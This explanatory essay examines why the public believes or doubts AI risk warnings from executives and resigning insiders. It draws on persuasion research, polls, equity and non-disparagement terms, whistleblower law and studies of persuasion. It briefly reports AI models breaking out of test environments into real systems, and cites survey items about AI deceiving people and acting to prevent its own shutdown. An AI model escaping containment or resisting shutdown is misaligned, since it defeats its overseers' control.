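A car buyer knows that the seller's friend will tend to overvalue the car, and can discount his estimate. People who hear an AI executive's warning may not know whether his financial stake leads him to overstate the danger or understate it. If he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, a listener who agrees with Serazio that danger helps sell AI may settle on 5 percent, while one who thinks he is trying not to frighten regulators may settle on 20 percent. If a survey averaged many such answers, these corrections for the same stake could partly cancel out, and researchers might wrongly conclude that nobody had taken it into account.

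The discount can also fade. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951), students read articles on topics such as atomic submarines, some attributed to trustworthy sources and others to untrustworthy ones. Immediately afterwards, the net share who had moved towards the article's position was about 23 percent for trustworthy sources and 7 percent for untrustworthy ones. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, mainly because the students had stopped connecting the claims with their sources, not because they had forgotten who wrote the articles.

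A message from an untrustworthy source can become more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it appears mainly under certain conditions, such as when people learn that the source is unreliable only after reading the message. Someone could easily watch an alarming video about AI, learn the next day that a campaign group paid for it, and a month later remember the warning but not who funded it.

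### Why disclosure can misfire

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse, even though it seems an obvious way to make people careful. In their experiment, estimators judged the value of the coins in several jars after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, so their advice was useful.

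The experiment had three versions. In one, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and estimators learned of this in only one of them.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
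| High estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical. The gap between the advice and their estimates grew from a little over $3 to about $6. But the advice had risen by about $4, so their estimates still went up. Estimators earned less than they did without disclosure, and advisers earned more.

Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading estimators who had been warned, and they may also have raised their figures to offset the scepticism they expected. Estimators corrected too little, partly because a number can influence people's guesses even when they distrust it. If an executive says there is a 25 percent chance of disaster, a sceptical listener may reduce that to 10 percent without asking whether he would have guessed anything near that on his own.

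In 2011 the same researchers reported similar results with advice about house prices. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosure could also pressure people. When an adviser admitted that he would gain if they chose the worse of two prize draws, people trusted his advice less but followed it more often, apparently because refusing would have implied that he was corrupt. The pressure weakened when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could choose in private.

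Not every study has found this result. The title of Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters's 2013 article, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, summarizes their finding. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that mandatory disclosure led many advisers to avoid conflicts of interest when they had the choice. A newspaper that made outside writers list their investments in AI might likewise attract more writers who have none.

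AI warnings also differ from advice about jars of coins. Amodei speaks to millions of people, rivals and reporters criticise what he says, and his stake in Anthropic was public knowledge long before September 2026. This should make him more careful than an anonymous adviser in a laboratory. But nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to punish the forecaster for exaggerating, whereas experimenters can count the coins. Disclosure is probably more useful for paid creators, whose viewers may not know about the payment, though some viewers will still not discount the message enough.

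### How much should a warning change your mind about the speaker?

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that an AI executive sincerely fears the technology. You also think that 80 percent of sincere executives would issue a public warning, but that 60 percent of insincere ones would too, because warnings attract attention and recruits. After he issues one, the chance that he is sincere is

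(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66, or about 36 percent.

You have learned very little, because a warning is only a third more likely from a sincere executive than from an insincere one. Now suppose that instead he resigns and forfeits his shares. You think 20 percent of sincere executives would do this, but only 2 percent of insincere ones. The chance that he is sincere becomes

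(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.06 ÷ 0.074, or about 81 percent.

The same assumptions also give answers for executives who keep quiet or stay in their jobs.

| What the executive does | Sincere executives who would | Insincere executives who would | Your belief that he is sincere, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Does not warn the public | 20% | 40% | 18% |
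| Resigns and forfeits shares | 20% | 2% | 81% |
| Keeps his job and shares | 80% | 98% | 26% |

Critics often ask why executives don't resign if they are frightened. With these figures, staying is only weak evidence that an executive is insincere, because most sincere executives would stay too. They might think they could do more good inside the company, or they might need the salary.

The effect of a resignation depends heavily on the assumption that only 2 percent of insincere executives would resign and give up their shares. If the figure were 10 percent, perhaps because some had a better offer or a grudge against their employer, the belief would rise only to 46 percent. To judge a real resignation, you would therefore want to know what the person gave up and what he did next.

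These calculations concern only whether the executive means what he says, not whether AI is dangerous. His fear is evidence of danger only to the extent that he would be more likely to feel it if AI were dangerous. If his company mainly hires people who already fear AI, many of its staff will be sincerely afraid whether or not the danger is real, so their fear is weak evidence. This is the knowledge bias from the river experiment, and forfeiting shares does not remove it. It would be better evidence if a sceptic joined the company and became frightened by what he saw there.

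### Distrusted leaders, believed warnings

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29 percent "not so much" and 45 percent none), while 21 percent had some and 3 percent had a lot. In Anthropic's large survey of Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed.

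People have little trust in AI leaders, but most do not regard their warnings as a trick. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of respondents in Politico's September poll thought leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent called the warnings marketing, and about a quarter chose neither explanation.

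Quinnipiac and Politico polled different people, but if both samples represent the same public, we can calculate the minimum overlap between their answers. Even if everyone who called the warnings marketing also distrusted AI leaders, about 48 percent of Americans would distrust the leaders without calling their warnings marketing. At least 24 percent would distrust the leaders but think they believe their own warnings.

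This combination is reasonable because Quinnipiac's question about trust covers much more than honesty. A tenant might believe her landlord when he says the boiler could explode and still not trust him to repair it. The warning might even be her main reason for distrusting him, if he has known about the boiler for years and kept collecting rent. Likewise, someone who thinks Amodei really fears AI may trust him less because he continues to build it.

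Timing may also have helped. Politico began polling the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and his rivals supported him. Respondents who thought a slowdown would hurt AI companies would have had the same reason to believe Amodei as Walster's readers had to believe the criminal, since both seemed to be arguing against their own interests. This explanation depends on respondents having thought so, and neither poll's published results cover that.

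Perhaps people believed the message because they already agreed with it. Politico's pollsters could partly test this by checking whether people who saw a high risk of extinction were more likely to call the leaders sincere. A strong link would fit this explanation, but it could also mean that people became afraid because the leaders seemed sincere. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a prominent warning to tell the two explanations apart.

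The sleeper effect is a poor explanation for the answers about sincerity, since Politico's question reminded people who was giving the warnings. It might help explain why so many people believe AI is dangerous, if they first heard this from executives they distrusted and later stopped thinking about who had said it. Others may have heard the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio and concluded that the executives were telling the truth this time.

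The 26 percent probably understates how many people suspect a selfish motive, because marketing is only one such motive. A respondent who thinks executives want rules that will drive out small competitors, for example, might not call that marketing. Someone who agreed with Serazio that a warning can be both sincere and good for sales would have to choose one part of that view or neither.

Landymore called the sceptics "a loud minority" and concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The polls support the first description better than the second. People who call an executive sincere may still think he is wrong, and those who share his fear may not have got it from him. Bullock and colleagues found a link between distrust and support for regulation, so distrust may even make it easier for executives to win that support. A voter who thinks AI companies are reckless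 can agree that they need supervision without admiring Sam Altman.

### Whom people would rather hear from

People tend to prefer experts outside the AI companies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025. When asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, respondents most often named university AI researchers, international bodies, nonprofit AI researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. But the most common sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators, so people do not necessarily get their information from those they trust most.

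Thirty percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody for guidance on safety. So did 35 percent of people who had never used AI and 29 percent of conservatives.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about the abilities of current AI. The 15 percent of adults with the lowest scores trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers. They also ranked technology companies first when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while the public as a whole ranked those companies fourth. Among high scorers, 26 percent trusted nobody.

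The test of AI knowledge partly measured distrust of AI companies. Answers saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown counted as knowledge, and people who believe these things have an obvious reason to worry about AI and its makers. The results therefore don't establish that people stop trusting AI companies as they learn more about AI. The finding that knowledgeable people are more cautious also suits the institute's campaign for a pause.

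University researchers came first on a list that included some very unpopular alternatives, so people may not trust them a great deal. In February 2025, Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked a national panel of 1,716 American adults to rate AI scientists and scientists in general from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable (*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, 2025).

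| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 |

AI scientists scored lower on all of these qualities, but the gap in trustworthiness was more than twice the gap in competence. Most people seem to accept that AI scientists know their subject but have more doubts about their motives and judgment. Some respondents may have pictured a professor and others an engineer at OpenAI, which would help explain why AI scientists did worse here than university researchers did in Bryson Gillette's survey. AI scientists' ratings did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more Americans were using AI.

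Scientists who warn about AI have an advantage over climate scientists because opinion of AI scientists is less politically divided. On the combined scale of 13 qualities, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did in 2023, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was only 0.28. Walter and colleagues collected their data before the quarrels of 2026, and the gap could widen if AI becomes a more partisan issue.

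### How to test the messenger

To test how much an executive's financial stake changes the effect of his warning, researchers could give everyone the same warning but randomly vary the speaker's name and job. The speaker might be the head of an AI company, a university researcher with no industry money, a campaigner paid from donations or an engineer who has just resigned. Some participants would also learn exactly what the speaker stood to gain. Polls about trust cannot isolate this effect, because people who trust executives differ in many other ways from people who don't.

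Other participants should read a reassuring message from the same speakers. If people believe an executive's warning more readily than his reassurance, while a professor is equally convincing either way, surprise is probably making the executive's warning more convincing. If they doubt both of his messages, they probably just distrust him. Before participants read the messages, the researchers should ask them what each speaker is likely to say and whether a warning would help or hurt his business, since Wood found that earlier researchers had seldom measured such expectations. Afterwards, they should ask participants separately whether they think the speaker is sincere and whether they think the claim is true.

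If 50 percent of participants believed the professor and 45 percent believed the executive, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Such an experiment, with four speakers and two messages, would have eight groups and need about 12,500 people, or more if the researchers also varied what participants know about the speaker's stake. They should also question everyone again a month later, in case the executive's warning has become more persuasive as people stop connecting it with him.

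## What happens when insiders give up money to speak?

Executives can warn about AI and keep their jobs and shares, but employees who publicly accuse their own company of recklessness may lose both.

### How pay keeps employees quiet

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's property in stages. Suppose a company grants an engineer $4 million in shares over four years, and the first eighth vests after six months. If she quits after five months, she gets none of them, but if she waits another month, she leaves with $500,000 in shares. She then has the same reason to wait for the next vesting date.

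Vested shares can keep people quiet too. Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they often depend on sales organised by the company, and the company may exclude its critics. Companies also ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if a researcher publicly accuses one of them, the others may be reluctant to hire him.

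Geoffrey Hinton was the best-known early example of an insider who left before speaking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton quit Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. He was 75, so he probably worried less than most engineers about his next job.

### OpenAI's exit terms

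Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although he expected to lose his vested equity (rights to a part of OpenAI's profits), which was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all the shares they had earned. The same day, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

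Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. The documents made his explanation harder to accept, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released them from their non-disparagement promises unless those promises were mutual.

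The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out, because employees who signed and stayed silent gave the company no reason to. Nobody knows how many people it silenced. The reversal removed the risk to Kokotajlo's shares, but his refusal is no less convincing, because he thought he would lose the money when he refused.

On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to do four things:

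- stop using non-disparagement agreements, or threats to vested pay, to prevent criticism about risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- refrain from punishing employees who go public after other channels have failed

The 13 signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

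Two years later, people were much more willing to sign. The July 2026 letter on pacing automated AI research had 1,134 signatures at first count, and Nolan later reported more than 1,300. According to Lichtenberg, the signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. An engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that his boss has also signed, so the letter is weak evidence that any one signatory would sacrifice something. It does show that some leaders of these companies were concerned. The signatories also asked the US government to support tools for a slowdown, which is easier than asking their own employers to slow down first.

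### Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

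He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood them but were trying to get there first because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He warned of superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He also wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this belief was "not a marketing stunt", and that senior people softened it for the press.

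paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a pseudonymous blog, also describes the later parts of the thread. Coxon objected that a private company should not be launching the final stage of AI development from its Slack, the chat program where office staff talk to each other. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The thread's first post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September and 169 million by 13 September. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the thread as reaching more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The post in which Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all" had 24.1 million views in a copy Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) published on 10 September, so most people who saw that he had quit probably did not read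 the whole thread.

Evan Hubinger replied less than 90 minutes after that post. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10 percent, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

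Dario Amodei did not dispute it either. The day after he published his essay calling for a slowdown, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. In an interview the same day, published as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. But Coxon had suggested a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". "Changed nothing" is too harsh, since Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but he did continue to develop AI after accepting Coxon's diagnosis.

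### What did Coxon give up?

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that employees there must stay six months before any shares vest. He left with none, about five weeks before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. If his grant had been like the imaginary engineer's, he would have earned $500,000 by staying silent for two more months, but the real amount is not public. The rest of the grant was pay for work he had not yet done, so losing it is more like turning down a well-paid job than giving away savings.

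By that measure Kokotajlo risked more, because he already owned his shares. But Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which may cost him more than the shares, because someone with three years of pretraining experience could probably have found another highly paid job within weeks. That part of the signal would look much weaker if he joined another AI company next year, or if the resignation made him rich in some other way.

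"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. That is true of Anthropic, but he still holds shares in OpenAI. He could profit if frightening people raises the value of every AI company, as some critics believe, or if his posts drove customers from Anthropic to OpenAI. But he was harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's, and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies. His shares are a reason to doubt that he had no financial interest, but they are a poor explanation for what he wrote.

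Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so when he called the company irresponsible, he seems to have meant that the race itself was irresponsible, even if everyone in it followed the rules. He feared that pressure would later lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process", and he thought that exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China was already helping to justify haste.

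His resignation is therefore better evidence of what he believes than of misconduct at Anthropic. He did not reveal a hidden accident or a falsified test, although the headline on Mills's article calls him a whistleblower. His most useful disclosure was that his colleagues were privately afraid, which Hubinger and Marks immediately confirmed.

### The sceptics and the replies

Many critics said he had too little experience. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said he was surprised that anyone could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, also mentioned six weeks, though she said it might have been a few months. Reports differ on when he started, but this matters little because he had already spent more than two years at OpenAI.

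In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) criticised Coxon's forecast and called stories of human extinction by 2030 absurd. But he defended Coxon against false claims about his career and against the charge, made without real evidence, that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus thought Coxon was a good witness to what people at the two companies think and a weaker one on other subjects. This distinction is sensible, because Coxon had trained models but had not worked on alignment, and experience in pretraining does not make someone an expert on how civilisations end.

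Hamiel (2026) called the prediction "preposterous" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* and blamed the atmosphere inside the industry. This objection is harder to answer because it can be true even if Coxon is honest. It amounts to a charge of knowledge bias, which giving up shares does not remove. Resignations are also a biased sample of opinion, since an engineer who decides the danger is small has no reason to quit or to announce that view.

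Confirmation from colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because they work in the same atmosphere. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may be more worried because they know more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its earliest employees, who have had the most time to be promoted, may have been the most frightened when they joined. A survey comparing employees' fears before and after they were hired could help separate these explanations.

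Other critics suspected a campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. It shows that Coxon wanted publicity, which he never hid. There was less evidence for claims about links to fellowships funded by safety donors, though paddo also found no answer to them.

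In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, had already rejected the idea that the fear was marketing. He wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still give up their equity once Anthropic's share offering brought in billions. But destroying one engineer's shares would not give anyone a 1 percent better chance, so Thomas can keep his without contradicting himself. For the same reason, his offer costs him nothing and is much weaker evidence than Coxon's departure.

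Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon didn't say what people should do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, but only governments or companies could impose one. Ordinary readers of the thread would have learned that they might be dead by 2030, but very little about how to prevent it.

### Why did so many people see it?

People more senior than Coxon had already said much the same thing. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's first post drew nearly 28 times as many views as Leike's.

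The money Coxon gave up can't explain much of the response to the post, because Mills didn't report it until the evening of 9 September, when the post already had over 115 million views. Some readers may have guessed that quitting was expensive, but Kokotajlo gave up more in 2024 and never drew a response on this scale. The forfeited shares may have helped people believe Coxon once they had heard of him.

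paddo thinks that the replies made the difference, because current staff had not publicly backed earlier resignations in this way. The timing fits, since Hubinger answered so quickly. His reply alone had 40.2 million views by 10 September, more than six times as many as Leike's resignation. But the causation may also run the other way. A post that is already spreading attracts replies from important people, and without hourly view counts it is hard to say which came first.

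The audience had changed as well. Garfinkle (2026) argues in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the message was old and that people were finally scared enough to believe it. Leike and Sharma had resigned before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Readers in September could connect Coxon's warning to these incidents. But the July letter also followed the Hugging Face break-in and drew far less attention, so the incidents can't be the whole explanation. A letter about policy tools is also less dramatic than a young man quitting his job.

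Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that talk of extinction had returned just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares. The planned offerings gave business reporters a reason to care about trouble at Anthropic, but they are less convincing as a motive for Coxon's resignation. A company trying to excite investors would be unlikely to start with an employee calling it irresponsible, and Coxon had given up the shares that would have let him benefit. Serazio could still be right that the attention helped Anthropic, whatever Coxon intended.

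All these conditions were present at once, so one case can't show how much each contributed. Luck may have mattered too. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which thousands of people chose among 48 unknown songs. They split most participants into eight separate groups, where people could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely did very badly, but success among the rest was hard to predict. Coxon's post might have had 5 million views if it had gone up a week later.

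To learn more, researchers would need to compare many resignations, including ones that hardly anyone noticed, and record what each person gave up, when the public found out, and whether colleagues agreed.

### What the law now protects

California has the most directly relevant protections in the United States. Its general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells the government or a supervisor about a suspected breach of the law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a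 single incident.

A developer may not punish these employees for such reports or use a contract to prevent them. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

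SB 53's protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably most engineers. To be protected, these employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or posts on X, so it omits the last of the four requests in the Right to Warn letter. It also doesn't replace unvested shares when somebody resigns.

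Coxon would have gained little from it. He worked on pretraining, spoke to the public, and described a dangerous race without reporting a particular hazard at Anthropic. An employee whose job was to look for faults in safety tests, and who had found a specific one, would be in a much stronger position.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Federal rules forbid companies from stopping staff who want to report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. Once a company's shares trade publicly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The act could cover a researcher who knows that a prospectus misdescribes a safety test, but not one who thinks an honestly described product is too dangerous to build. In the European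 Union, whistleblower protections were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to extend protection nationwide. It would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, and would stop employers from making staff sign those rights away. Even this bill would mainly protect people who report to the authorities or to their employer. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year on employees' reports under SB 53, which should give the first official indication of how often employees use that law.

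## Do warnings change what people think or do?

Several researchers have tested whether warnings about AI change people's opinions, and most of the changes they found were small. They gave people a warning and either asked for their opinions before and after, or compared them with people who read something else. These studies are more direct evidence than view counts, which can't show whether a warning such as Jacob Coxon's changed anyone's mind.

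### Reading an argument, hearing a talk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate. In the main poll, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. Estimates averaged 24 percent, and reading an argument raised them by only about 1.3 percentage points. Even that increase may be partly noise. If the roughly 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in 15.

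One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, yet they found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. An appeal to expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that this appeal included 5 percent as an example of an expert's estimate, so someone who had just answered 20 percent might reasonably lower their answer.

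In a small first round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused the overall drop, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. Forty people are too few to prove much, but the first round may be closer to ordinary life, where anyone who hears Dario Amodei's warnings will probably also hear Jensen Huang's reassurances. AI Impacts called the whole exercise "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

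A live event seems to have moved people more. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

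The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50 to 70 percent, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. If the middle answer moves from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, the median rises by 20 points, even if most answers stay the same.

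| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, probably because the arguments were new to them. If so, each round of publicity about AI danger leaves fewer people for the next one to persuade. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent agreed before it began that the risk should be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the room expected. Soares also gave the talk and co-authored both the survey and the book.

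Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", changes readers' opinions, and found little or no effect. They also had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other experts barely changed, and the result on loss of human control was inconclusive. The change in their overall view of AI is more reliable than the change in their faith in safety testing, part of which may have occurred because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading.

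Random assignment deals with most of these problems. Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One group read a frightening article about AI, one read a hopeful article about ways to reduce the danger, one read a mixture, and the fourth was a control group. The frightening article increased people's perception of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in development most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences among the three could be due to chance.

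Johanna used only one article for each tone, so something else about the articles could have caused the differences. She also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on large-scale risks, paid for her study, but the results only partly supported the idea that fear works.

A story about one person may be more effective than argument or statistics. In a study led by the student Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions of each story focused on a single victim and others on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more. The most compelling was about an imaginary victim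 of an AI-designed nerve agent, so a danger doesn't have to be real yet for this approach to work. The approach is harder to use with extinction, which would leave no outside observers to feel sorry for the victim.

People in all these studies answered soon after reading or listening, and their opinions may have returned to what they were within a week. The September 2026 warnings were a much larger but uncontrolled test. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. The warnings may have changed what people thought about human survival, but they apparently did not turn many more people against AI in general.

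### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement appeared, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are "not constructive". The argument is that the public, reporters and lawmakers have limited attention, and that extinction is dramatic enough to take a large share of it, leaving less for present harms such as biased software rejecting a tenant. This could happen even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere.

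Psychologists have a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry". It holds that people can only worry so much, so becoming more worried about one thing makes them less worried about others. For example, parents whose child falls seriously ill may stop worrying about the leaking roof. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed the idea in 1991, and Elke Weber later applied it to climate change.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of whether a new threat makes people worry less about an existing one. In 2021 Darrick Evensen and colleagues reported that British people's concern about climate change had stayed roughly the same after the pandemic began. Matthew Sisco, Weber and others later found that as attention to the pandemic rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Attention seems to be more limited than worry.

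Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ mainly in content.

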